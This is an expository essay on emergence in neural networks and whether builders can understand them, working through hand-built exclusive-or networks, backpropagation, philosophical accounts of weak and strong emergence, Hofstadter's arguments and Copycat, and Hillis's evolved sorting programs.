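# Emergence in neural networks and whether their builders can understand it

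## Networks, emergence and four tests of understanding

A neural network is a system of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Its builders choose how many units it has and which connect to which, but they don't write out the steps it should follow. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does well on a large set of examples. Today's language models are neural networks, as were the far smaller "connectionist" networks that psychologists and computer scientists built in the 1980s. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarizes the resulting gap: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

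That gap raises two old questions. The first is whether intelligence can emerge from parts that have none, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued from 1979 that it would have to. The second is whether the people who built such a system would understand it. Interpretability research tries to give them that understanding by finding out what a trained network represents and how it computes. Both "emerge" and "understand" have several meanings, though, and some apparent disagreements arise only because people use these words in different senses.

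### A network small enough to work by hand

A single unit, or neuron, does very little. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that number arrived on, adds up the products, and passes on a number, called its activation, that depends on the total. In the simplest kind, the threshold unit, the activation is 1 if the total exceeds a fixed threshold (the unit "fires") and 0 otherwise.

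Exclusive-or is the classic exercise. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit cannot compute this. Suppose the unit has weights w1 and w2 and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w1 and w2 each exceed t. But then w1 + w2 exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1, when it should not.

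Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give the general reason. A network that runs straight from inputs to outputs tends to treat similar inputs alike, and in exclusive-or the inputs that overlap least need the same answer. The way out is to put hidden units in between, units that are neither input nor output and that recode the problem. Two are enough here:

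- h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5
- h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5
- the output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5

| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So h1 means "at least one input is on", h2 means "both are on", and the output means "at least one, but not both". A person chose every number in this network and can say what each is for.

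### What changes when training picks the numbers

Training usually starts from small random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and computes an error E, commonly half the squared difference. For each weight it then works out the slope: how fast E would rise if that weight went up a little. Every weight takes a small step downhill,

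Δw = −η × ∂E/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it thousands or billions of times.

The method doesn't work with threshold units, because their output is flat everywhere except at the jump, and a flat curve doesn't show which way to change the weights. Rumelhart and his co-authors therefore used a smooth curve, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−total)), whose slope at an output o is o(1 − o). Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the correct answer is 1. Its error signal is the shortfall times the slope, 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of a connection that carried an activation of 1 increases by 0.096 × 0.5 = 0.048.

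Hidden units have no target output, so the procedure calculates their error signals from those of the units they feed. For each hidden unit, it multiplies each of those signals by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. The method is called backpropagation because the signals travel from the output back towards the input. No one decides at any point what a hidden unit should represent.

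Training can produce surprising results even in a tiny network. Rumelhart and colleagues had designed an exclusive-or network by hand with one hidden unit, which turns on when both inputs are on and then shuts off the output. When they trained a network of the same shape, it settled after 558 sweeps through the four cases on roughly the reverse design, in which the hidden unit turns on when neither input is on. Both designs are correct, and the only way to learn which one a training run has produced is to inspect the trained network.

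The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* offers a slightly harder case: if x is true, answer y, otherwise answer z. A person would give one hidden unit the job of detecting "x and y", give another "z and not x", and let either switch on the output. After 10,000 passes through the eight examples, one training run gave this instead:

- h1 = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)
- h2 = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)
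- output = logistic(−4.42h1 + 6.64h2 + 4.95)

(Relu leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into 0.) The network is within 1% of the right answer in every case, and a patient reader can work out why. The 4.95 keeps the output on by default. The unit h1 switches it off except when x is false and z is true, and h2 switches it back on when x and y are both true. The design works well, but hardly anyone would have come up with it. Another run can give quite different weights, and according to the textbook, realistic problems have too many parameters for anyone to attempt such a reading. Its next example, a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, already has 407,050 adjustable numbers.

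Language models are larger still, by a factor of thousands or more, and most use a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, for each position, the network computes how much each earlier position matters to it and copies information from those positions in proportion. This lets a pronoun pick up information from the noun it stands for. In the other step, ordinary units of the kind described above work on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the numbers already in the list. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that came next in the training text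 more probable. Further training then shapes how the model answers people.

### Weak and strong emergence

The computer designer Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, explains emergence with a snowflake. Its symmetry, like whirlpools and water's boiling point, follows from the rules by which water molecules interact, but those rules look much simpler than any of these phenomena and hardly suggest them. An emergent property, in this sense, belongs to a whole system, is not specified in any part, and is hard to foresee from the rules for the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* entry describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado cannot exist without its air and dust, yet one can understand tornadoes fairly well without knowing any particle physics.

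The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions "but only by simulation". The main example in his *Weak Emergence* (1997) is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by one rule. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads wildly before settling down after 1,103 steps. Every step follows from the rule, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern grows for ever is to run it.

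Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop text he reworked for publication in 2006, Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, *even in principle*, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case. The terms are not quite settled. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" to mean only that the result is unexpected, and the strong emergence that Bedau attacks is the doctrine that wholes have irreducible causal powers over their parts.

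On neural networks, however, the two philosophers agree. Bedau names connectionist modelling among the sciences in which weak emergence is commonplace, and Chalmers lists connectionist networks beside the Game of Life as core examples of properties that are deducible, if perhaps with great difficulty. This seems plainly right. The weights and the input fix what a network computes, and anyone with enough time could do the sums on paper. Whether a network could be conscious is another matter. The dispute over whether builders can understand what they have built concerns weak emergence. (Some writers on language models also use "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.)

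Bedau's strict definition requires that there be no derivation except by simulation, regardless of what anyone knows. That would be difficult to establish for a trained network. A looser sense fits practice better. People find out which weights a training run will produce by running it, and what the trained network can do by trying it, because they have no quicker route. This sense allows that a quicker route may be found. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, would build something close to this into the definition. On that account, a system's large-scale states are weakly emergent only if they are also compressible, meaning that they have a description much shorter than a full record of the parts. An emergent ability would then have a short description, so there would still be hope of explaining it, though the description may be hard to find.

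### Four meanings of "understand"

People who say that they understand a network, or that nobody does, may have any of four abilities in mind, each of which can serve as a test.

1. The making test: can one say how the network came about, including its layout, its training examples and its learning rule?
2. The parts test: can one say what its units, or patterns across its units, represent?
3. The tracing test: can one follow how those parts turn a given input into an output?
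4. The prediction test: can one say what the network will do in cases nobody has tried, or correct it where it goes wrong?

Builders pass the making test almost by definition. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) argues that people understand the training code well enough to teach it, but that their understanding of the trained result is "massively more shallow". Most interpretability research aims at the parts and tracing tests. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms behind a network's behaviour. It adds that practitioners do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so there is no agreed standard for passing the tracing test.

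The prediction test comes from physics. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) applies Richard Feynman's guideline by asking whether anyone can say something about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. Anyone who could predict all of the behaviour this way would have found the derivation that Bedau's strict weak emergence rules out. Partial prediction is easier, and some of it is possible without tracing each case step by step. Bedau points out that someone who watches many random starts of the Game of Life can measure how often gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, soon appear. The resulting law predicts well on average but doesn't explain what happens on any single grid.

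The exclusive-or network shows how much the tests differ. Chalmers regards exclusive-or as a case where the properties of the whole follow obviously from those of the parts, so if the tests give different results here, they will do so for any network.

A person who has trained such a network and kept every record, including the four examples, the learning rate and the random starting weights, passes the making test completely but may not know whether the hidden unit detects "both" or "neither". Larger networks add a further difficulty. Chalmers (1992) explains in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* that the individual units of a connectionist system need not mean anything alone, and that the meaning may lie in a pattern of activity across many units, called a distributed representation.

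Correct labels for the parts of the hand-made network, h1 as "at least one" and h2 as "both", are not enough to pass the tracing test. One also has to know how the network uses those parts, because the same two hidden units can be combined to compute different functions. If the output fires when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5, the network computes exclusive-or. If it fires when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5, the network computes "or", and if the threshold on that sum is raised to 1.5, it computes "and".

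The usual way to find out is ablation, which means switching off part of the network and seeing what changes. If h2 is held at 0, the network still gets three cases right but now fires when both inputs are on, so h2 evidently serves to stop the output from firing in that case. If h1 is held at 0, the output never fires. But ablation can miss a unit's role when another unit duplicates it. If the network had a second copy of h2, also with a weight of −1 to the output, switching off either copy alone would change nothing, because the other would still stop the output from firing. An experimenter who tested only one copy at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

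A successful trace also doesn't have to be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or, then tested every sub-network with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that did the task perfectly. On average, the units in each could be interpreted as logical operations in 535.8 consistent ways. In further networks, as they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These networks are very small, and training one network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers. Méloux and colleagues also allow that someone who wants only to predict and control a network might not mind having many explanations, which is fair as long as the explanations lead to the same predictions.

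Two networks can give the same answers by different procedures. In a second exclusive-or network, g1 fires if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, g2 fires if x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5, and the output fires if g1 + g2 exceeds 0.5. It matches the first network on all four standard cases. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates his distinction with a cash register, which adds whether it works in decimal or binary, with gears or chips. The two exclusive-or networks agree on what they compute but follow different procedures, so their outputs can differ when the inputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. If the inputs are sensor readings and anything below 0.5 counts as off, two readings of 0.4 should give 0. The second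 network outputs 0, but the first adds the readings to get 0.8, which makes h1 fire and produces the wrong output.

Somebody who had traced the first network as "at least one, but not both" would not have predicted this fault, although the trace is accurate for every case in the table. Correcting the fault takes even more knowledge, because it requires changing the weights into the hidden units. Raising the threshold of h1 to 0.9 stops the network from firing for 0.4 and 0.4, but also for 0.8 and 0, when it should fire. The hidden units receive only the sum of the inputs, which is 0.8 for both pairs, so no choice of thresholds can separate them. The second network has different weights, but it also has faults of its own. It does not fire for 0.6 and 0.4, where the first network gives the right answer.

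## Hofstadter on mind as an emergent pattern, 1979–1985

Nobody would say that a single unit in an exclusive-or network thinks, since each does so little, and nobody says it of a single neuron either, though neurons are more complicated. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter tried to explain how thoughts could still come from neurons. The 777-page book covers logic, music, art and computing, and it won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction, according to *The man who would teach machines to think*.

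The argument about minds, which runs through several chapters and dialogues, is roughly as follows. A mind depends entirely on neurons, which follow fixed rules. Beliefs and intentions are patterns in the activity of many neurons. They don't appear in the rules, and people can describe them and find regularities in them without mentioning neurons. So a machine could have a mind too, if the right patterns arose in it. Hofstadter supports most of these steps with a story or an analogy, and some of the analogies prove less than he needs.

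### The computer that slowed at 35 users

In Chapter X of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on levels of description, Hofstadter tells a story about a time-sharing computer, a single machine that many people used at once from separate terminals. Two systems programmers told him that it coped well with up to about 35 users but then became so slow that one might as well go home. He jokingly suggested finding where the operating system stored the number 35 and changing it to 60. The number was not stored anywhere, because the limit came from the organization of the whole system. Hofstadter calls this kind of consequence an epiphenomenon. Philosophers often use the word for something that has no effects, but the slowdown did affect users. Hofstadter's other example is a sprinter who reliably runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds, although the figure 9.3 is not stored anywhere in the sprinter's body.

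A machine that behaves this way is easy to invent. Suppose its fast memory has room for 700 blocks of data and each user's work needs 20, so 35 users just fit. When a 36th arrives, the machine has to keep moving blocks to and from a much slower disk, often fetching back what it has only just moved out, and everybody waits. Nobody wrote the number 35 into the machine, but anyone who knows the size of the memory and how much each user needs can get it by division, and can raise the limit to 60 by buying another 500 blocks of memory.

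The story shows only that a system can have a stable, measurable property that none of its parts contains, so looking for such a part is a waste of time. The property may still be easy to explain, and there may be a simple way to change it.

This matters for Hofstadter's guess in chapter XIX, on the prospects of AI, that an intelligent program would have no special memory locations that one could alter to make it cleverer or more interested in baseball. He expects small changes to make almost no difference, just as people stay much the same while neurons die every day, and large ones to damage the program. He may be right about some programs, but the absence of a stored "interest in baseball" is no evidence for his guess. The imaginary computer has no stored 35, yet a single quantity, the size of its memory, controls the limit.

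Hofstadter makes a better point in chapter X about the old saying that computers do only what people tell them to do. He agrees that this is true, but replies that people don't know in advance what their instructions will lead to, so a program can surprise its author while following them exactly.

### What a high-level description gives up

Hofstadter borrows the word "chunking" from the psychology of chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot briefly showed masters and beginners a position and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters did far better, and when they made mistakes, they tended to put a whole group of pieces in the wrong place, as if they had remembered the group as one thing. Their advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random.

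Scientists chunk too, and a gas is the cleanest example. The pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a thin gas obey

pV = NkT,

where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. No molecule has a temperature or a pressure. A person who could talk only about individual molecules, with their positions, speeds and collisions, could not even state this law, while engineers used it with profit long before physicists agreed that molecules existed.

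That premise needs a qualification, because physicists can translate the law's terms into facts about molecules if they take averages. Adding up the pushes of N molecules of mass m on the walls gives pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. Combined with the gas law, this means that the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT. So temperature can be described in terms of molecules, but only for a very large number of them.

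Hofstadter accepts such translations. In chapter XX, in a passage reproduced in course notes from Rutgers University, he writes that one event may count as the cause of another because "the one is a translation, on another level of description, of the other". He adds that an explanation of mind must allow causes to run downwards as well as upwards. Read with the remark about translation, this is a much weaker claim than the strong emergence that Bedau attacked, in which wholes have irreducible powers over their parts, though it sounds similar when taken alone. A decision and the neural activity are the same events under two descriptions, so the decision doesn't make the neurons behave differently. Hofstadter insists that "Neurons run in the same simple way the whole time."

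A chunked description is simple enough to use, but it doesn't allow exact prediction. Hofstadter's example is the way people deal with one another. They think about a friend in terms of moods and habits, not particles, and get only a fair idea of what the friend will do. Even if the friend is deterministic, the description isn't, because it leaves out details that sometimes matter.

Describing a gas by its averages instead of its individual molecules loses almost nothing. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and the typical relative size of random fluctuations shrinks as 1/√N, to about six parts in a trillion. Averages may work much less well for minds. Hofstadter contrasts the gas with a pinball machine, where a tiny difference in how the ball hits one bumper determines the rest of its path. A computer behaves in both ways, because the jostling of electrons in its wires averages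 out, but a single changed bit can send a program down a completely different path. Whether thinking is more like the gas or the pinball machine is a factual question about brains that can't be answered from the gas law.

### Aunt Hillary

The best-known version of the argument is the *Ant Fugue*, a dialogue between chapters X and XI. An anteater tells his friends about Aunt Hillary, an ant colony he talks with. He draws trails in the damp ground, the ants change their routes, and he reads her answer from the new trails. He also eats some of the ants, which Aunt Hillary doesn't mind. She is witty, although the ants themselves are dim.

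The anteater then explains how Aunt Hillary works. An ant responds only to what is near it. If enough ants happen upon the same job, they form a team; otherwise the effort stops. Some teams, which are the colony's signals, take ants of a particular type to a place that lacks them and break up there. Signals combine into larger teams, and the highest-level teams are what Hofstadter calls symbols, which correspond to Aunt Hillary's concepts. Her knowledge lies in how the different types of ant are distributed around the colony, and no individual ant has any of it.

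These symbols are active, meaning that each is a piece of the system that starts up when conditions suit it and then sets off other symbols. A letter on a page, by contrast, does nothing until somebody reads it. If the symbols in a head were like letters, the head would need a reader inside it, who would need symbols in turn, and so on without end. Hofstadter answers a related worry, that a machine would need rules telling it to apply its rules, in the same way. The rules at the bottom, he says, "are embedded in the hardware, and they run without permission".

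A second story in the dialogue distinguishes the colony from its ants. Before Aunt Hillary, another colony lived on the same ground, the brilliant mathematician Johant Sebastiant Fermant. A storm flooded the area. Most of the ants floated to safety, but the water destroyed their organization, and when they regrouped they formed Aunt Hillary, who has no gift for mathematics. If one accepts the story, the arrangement of the parts makes the person, and the same parts arranged differently can make somebody else.

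The dialogue shows that "the colony understands nothing" doesn't follow from "no ant understands anything", since the same inference applied to neurons would prove that people understand nothing. It doesn't show that a colony could think. Real colonies forage and build nests but don't hold conversations, and Hofstadter stipulates that this one does, which is exactly what a sceptic would doubt. He also says very little about how a trail comes to mean one thing and not another; the anteater can simply read it.

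### Questions about neural complexes

In Chapter XI, Hofstadter asks what in a brain could play the part of Aunt Hillary's symbols. He doubts that there is one neuron for each concept and finds it more plausible that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons, or neural complex. He then lists what nobody knew: whether a neuron could belong to several complexes, and if so, how many; how many neurons two complexes could share; and whether different people had the same complexes, in the same places, with the same overlaps.

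A toy example shows why overlap makes a brain hard to read. Suppose a brain has ten neurons, and each concept is a group of three that fire together. If the groups cannot overlap, there is room for only three concepts, and reading them is trivial. Allowing any group of three makes room for 120, but the active concepts can then be ambiguous. If the concepts on neurons 1, 2, 3 and on neurons 3, 4, 5 are both active, the five firing neurons contain ten different groups of three, so an observer cannot tell which two concepts the brain is using.

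Partial overlap is a good compromise. If two groups may share at most one neuron, there is room for 13 concepts. Two concepts can then be active at once without producing a false third, because any other group of three drawn from their neurons would share at least two with one of them, which the rule forbids. However, the observer has to know which 13 groups are in use. Hofstadter asked how far complexes overlap, and the answer would also affect how hard it is to understand a brain from its neurons.

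Hofstadter also considers a worse possibility, that the same neurons might carry several concepts by firing in different patterns. Even a complete list of the groups of neurons would then not be enough to identify the concepts.

Hofstadter drew on experiments that gave conflicting evidence about whether memories are stored in particular places in the brain. Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes and then removed pieces of their cortex. How badly the rats did depended on how much he removed and hardly at all on where he removed it. When the surgeon Wilder Penfield touched single points on patients' exposed brains with an electrode, some patients reported specific scenes from the past, though later researchers doubted that many of these were real memories. Hofstadter accepts both results and suggests that the brain might either store a memory locally in many copies or rebuild it from activity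 all over the brain, which stimulating a single spot could trigger. If there are many copies, removing one would not erase the memory, so a simple ablation would fail to locate it, just as it fails to show what a duplicated hidden unit does.

Chapter XII compares brains to maps of the United States that different people have filled in from memory, inventing whatever they didn't know. Everyone would include New York and the main highways, but two people's small towns would match only where both happened to know the same area. Hofstadter expected minds to match in about the same way, on large landmarks but not in detail. He had no measurements, and the comparison illustrates his expectation without giving a reason to believe it.

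### Whether people could understand a mind

In chapter XX of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter says that he sees "no Goedelian obstacle in the way of the eventual understanding of our minds". Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules can express ordinary arithmetic, there are truths about numbers that it cannot prove. The book's title leads many readers to expect a gloomier view than Hofstadter's, because Gödel's result can seem to imply that a mind can never understand itself.

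Hofstadter thinks it is reasonable to want to understand the working principles of brains in general, much as people understand those of car engines. He distinguishes this from understanding one brain in every detail, especially one's own. Rutgers University's notes describe a robot from the same chapter that illustrates the difficulty of understanding oneself in detail. The robot has a symbol for itself that takes part in its decisions, but it can't monitor all of its own processes, so it can't trace where a decision came from. Hofstadter thinks the feeling of free will comes from this mixture of self-knowledge and ignorance.

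Human brains may still simply be too weak to work out how they function. Hofstadter remarks that a giraffe's brain probably runs on much the same principles as a human one, and no giraffe will ever work them out. People might be just above the necessary level of intelligence, or just below it. If they are below it, the principles would still be perfectly clear to someone more intelligent.

The comparison with a car engine is the weak point. The general principles of engines are useful because engines have the same parts, so a mechanic who knows how a fuel pump works can find and check the pump in an unfamiliar car. Knowing the general principles of a neural network does not give anyone a list of parts to look for. This knowledge passes the making test but leaves the other three tests open.

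So the comparison works only if brains, or trained networks, resemble one another at some level between single neurons and whole behaviour. This is the third question about neural complexes. If the complexes are alike from brain to brain, we can learn something about all brains by working them out in one. Otherwise, general principles about brains may be true but not much help with any particular brain.

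Self-reference isn't a problem for the builders of an artificial network, because they aren't trying to understand themselves. Hofstadter comes closest to their situation in the last of the speculations that end chapter XIX, where he asks whether people will understand intelligence and consciousness once they have made an intelligent program. He answers "sort of", depending on what "understand" means, and compares it to understanding Bach, which one may do by taking the music apart or by being moved by it. His answer is a little evasive, but he does concede that having built the program would not settle the matter.

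### Waking up from the Boolean dream

A few years after *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter turned the book's description of minds into an attack on how most researchers were trying to build them. He published it as an Indiana University technical report, *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation* (Hofstadter, 1982), and it reappeared in his 1985 collection *Metamagical Themas* as *Waking Up from the Boolean Dream*. The dream is that of George Boole, the nineteenth-century logician who hoped that the rules of logic were the laws of thought.

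AI programs of the time mostly worked on lists of symbols. A program might contain a token for "dog", a token for "mammal" and a rule that led from one to the other. Hofstadter objects that such a token is as passive as a letter on a page. The program moves it around, and only the programmer sees meaning in it. In a brain, he says, no central program manipulates the symbols. They exist within the brain's activity and trigger one another, and the orderly reasoning that people notice in themselves results from this.

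Hofstadter disagreed with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, about where the interesting part of cognition happens. Simon had said that everything interesting happens above a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognize one's mother. Hofstadter thought nearly everything interesting happens below that threshold, including the processes that let us recognize her. Another example is a newspaper puzzle that scrambles the letters of a word. A computer can try every order and look each one up in a dictionary. People find that the letters drift together into plausible groups, separate and rejoin, and they have very little control over this. Hofstadter calls such processes subcognitive. He thought AI programs were so rigid because rules written only for the conscious steps copy the results of thinking and leave out what produces them. *The man who would teach machines to think*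 quotes a New York Times piece in which he said he wanted AI "stood on its head" and built from the bottom up.

"Floating" is a metaphor until someone says how a symbol relates to the neurons beneath it. To make it more exact, let x be the complete state of the neurons and s the symbols active in that state. The symbol level floats if the present s is enough to determine the next one, so that two values of x with the same s never lead to different symbols a moment later. The first exclusive-or network fails this test when its inputs are sensor readings, because two pairs of readings that both count as "off" can give different outputs.

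Stephen Cass, in an IEEE Spectrum review of a later book by Hofstadter, raises this worry with an example from chip design. For years, chip designers worked with logic gates and ignored the underlying physics, until they tried to pack the devices closer together and the physics interfered. Cass argues that brains also work at an awkward scale, so it may be unsafe to ignore what they are made of. He doesn't identify anything in the biology that a computer would lack, but Hofstadter still can't assume that the leaks are harmless.

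Leaks between levels also matter to Hofstadter's disagreement with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a physical system which manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligence requires. A defender of their view can cite Hofstadter's own chapter X, where he says that levels of nature are largely sealed off from one another, so people can understand their friends without knowing about quarks. If symbols are sealed off from neurons in the same way, the defender can argue, it should be possible to program the symbols directly and ignore the neurons. If they aren't, Hofstadter has to explain in what sense they form a level.

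A level of description can be accurate enough to be useful but too incomplete to build a model from. Forecasters describe weather in terms of fronts and storms, which are real, but the best forecasts have long come from computing the air's behaviour at a great many points and letting the fronts form, because rules about fronts alone miss too much. Hofstadter's argument depends on thought being similar. In 1982 he had good examples but no working system that demonstrated it, and top-down methods were capable of more than he expected. He had guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would beat every human at chess without being generally intelligent, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using massive search and hand-tuned rules for scoring positions.

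### Copycat

Hofstadter's constructive answer was Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters. He described the plan in a 1984 report and later built the program with his student Melanie Mitchell. A typical puzzle asks: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*. One can also defend *ijd*, because the last letter became a *d*, or *ijk*, because only a *c* should change and there isn't one. According to *Generative Creativity*, a set of University of Sussex lecture notes, there are at least three good answers, and Copycat tends to produce all three types.

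The program has a workspace that holds the letters and a network of concepts, the Slipnet, with a node for each letter and for ideas such as "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite". Small pieces of code called codelets do the program's work, each performing one small task, such as testing whether two neighbouring letters are consecutive in the alphabet. The program picks the next codelet from a pool at random, in proportion to its urgency. If the pool holds three codelets with urgencies of 6, 3 and 1, their chances of being picked next are 60%, 30% and 10%.

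A run on the *ijk* puzzle goes something like this:

1. Codelets notice that *b* follows *a* and *c* follows *b*, and build bonds between them. This activates "successor" in the Slipnet, and the program then adds more codelets that look for successors.
2. Others join the bonded letters into groups, so that *abc* and *ijk* each become a single run up the alphabet.
3. Others link things that play the same role. They pair *c* with *k*, because both are rightmost.
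4. A codelet compares *abc* with *abd* and proposes a rule, for example "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
5. The program adapts the rule to the new string and applies it, which gives *ijl*.

These steps can overlap, and codelets can destroy what earlier codelets built. A number called the temperature measures how badly the structures in the workspace fit together. When it is high, the program chooses almost at random. As a coherent view forms, the temperature falls and the choices become less random.

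Concepts can also slip to related ones. According to the University of Sussex's *Overview of Copycat*, codelets working on the string *iijjkk* may build the groups *ii*, *jj* and *kk*, and then one larger group in which each follows the last. "Rightmost letter" can then slip to "rightmost group", and the answer becomes *iijjll*. With *xyz* the usual rule fails, because *z* has no successor in Copycat's alphabet. The temperature rises sharply and the program starts to break down its structures. Sometimes it then pairs the *a* of *abc* with the *z* of *xyz*, as the two ends of the alphabet. Right slips to left and successor to predecessor, producing *wyz*, an answer no one wrote a rule for.

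The *Metacat Home Page*, which describes a successor to Copycat, says that behaviour emerges from codelets as an ant colony's does from its ants. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, groups Copycat with the brain and the immune system as systems in which many simple agents produce coordinated behaviour without central control. This seems right by the looser standard of weak emergence, since finding out how often Copycat will answer *wyz* means running it many times and counting.

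But the emergence starts at a much higher level than it does in a trained network. In the Copycat chapter of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), Hofstadter and Mitchell say the program is close in spirit to some connectionist systems, and place it on a "middle ground" that they consider the most useful level for studying fluid concepts. They treat a concept as spread over a region of the Slipnet, with a node at its centre and nearby nodes it can slip to. However, the builders chose and named those nodes and wrote every codelet. Copycat doesn't learn from examples, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next.

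This makes Copycat much easier to understand. Someone puzzled by a strange answer can go through the record of the run, find the moment when "opposite" became active, and see what the program did in response. Copycat passes the parts test because its parts were designed with known meanings. It also passes the tracing test because the trace is in words, though following it takes some patience. Its answers can still surprise the people who wrote it.

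Copycat also leaves out half of the *Ant Fugue*. Aunt Hillary's symbols form out of teams of ants that know nothing about them, whereas Hofstadter and Mitchell put "successor" into the Slipnet by hand and let only its use emerge. A network trained on the same puzzles would have to learn something equivalent to "successor" or solve them without it, and its builders would have no labelled node to inspect.

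## The 1980s dispute over building without understanding

Hofstadter and Mitchell had to decide what every part of Copycat meant before they could write it. In the second half of the 1980s, learning procedures such as backpropagation let other researchers skip that step, and they soon built small networks that could form the past tense of English verbs or read text aloud. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagreed about what this achieved. Some asked whether people could build an intelligence without understanding it, and others asked whether a working network would explain anything about minds. The arguments often mix these two questions, even though a network could work perfectly without explaining anything about minds.

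### Hillis and his sorting programs

In the essay that begins with the snowflake, Hillis calls emergence seductive because it seems to let people make an intelligence without first understanding one. If thought arose from connected neurons as whirlpools arise from water, a builder could connect enough artificial neurons and wait. Hillis objects that the idea doesn't specify what to build or explain why it would work. He also suspects that some people like it because their ignorance offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", letting them accept that thinking is physical and still believe that nobody will ever explain it.

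He himself thinks a builder needs to know some principles, though perhaps not many. Programmers can reproduce whirlpools and turbulence with imaginary particles that all have the same mass, move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulation preserves a few facts about them, such as the conservation of energy, and those are enough to produce whirlpools. However, the physicists who chose which facts to keep already knew a lot about fluids.

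The builder of an intelligence would also have to know how big to make it. Hillis reasoned that people commit fewer than 100 bits a second to long-term memory, so someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day would have stored less than 50 billion bits by the age of 20. He guessed that a machine would need a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. Today's largest language models take up far more than 100 billion bits, the top of that range.

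Hillis had already written a simulation of evolution in which each individual was a program for sorting numbers, made up of instructions to compare the numbers in two places and swap them if necessary. Programs that sorted well were more likely to survive and have offspring, which inherited a mix of their parents' instructions, with occasional random changes. After tens of thousands of generations, the population contained very efficient programs. Hillis admits that he doesn't understand in detail how they work, and that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

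A small program of this type is easy to explain. One that sorts four numbers compares places 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. The first two comparisons find the smaller number in each pair. Comparing those two puts the smallest number in place 1, and comparing the two larger ones puts the largest in place 4. The last comparison orders the two in the middle. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalls that he could see every line of his evolved programs but couldn't explain them this way.

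We can still be certain that such a program works. Mathematicians have proved that if a fixed list of comparisons correctly sorts every arrangement of 0s and 1s, it correctly sorts every list of numbers. For 16 numbers there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 arrangements, which a computer can check quickly. Someone who has run the check can predict the program's output for any list without knowing why those comparisons work. This kind of check is seldom possible for neural networks, because nobody can list every photograph or sentence that a network might be given.

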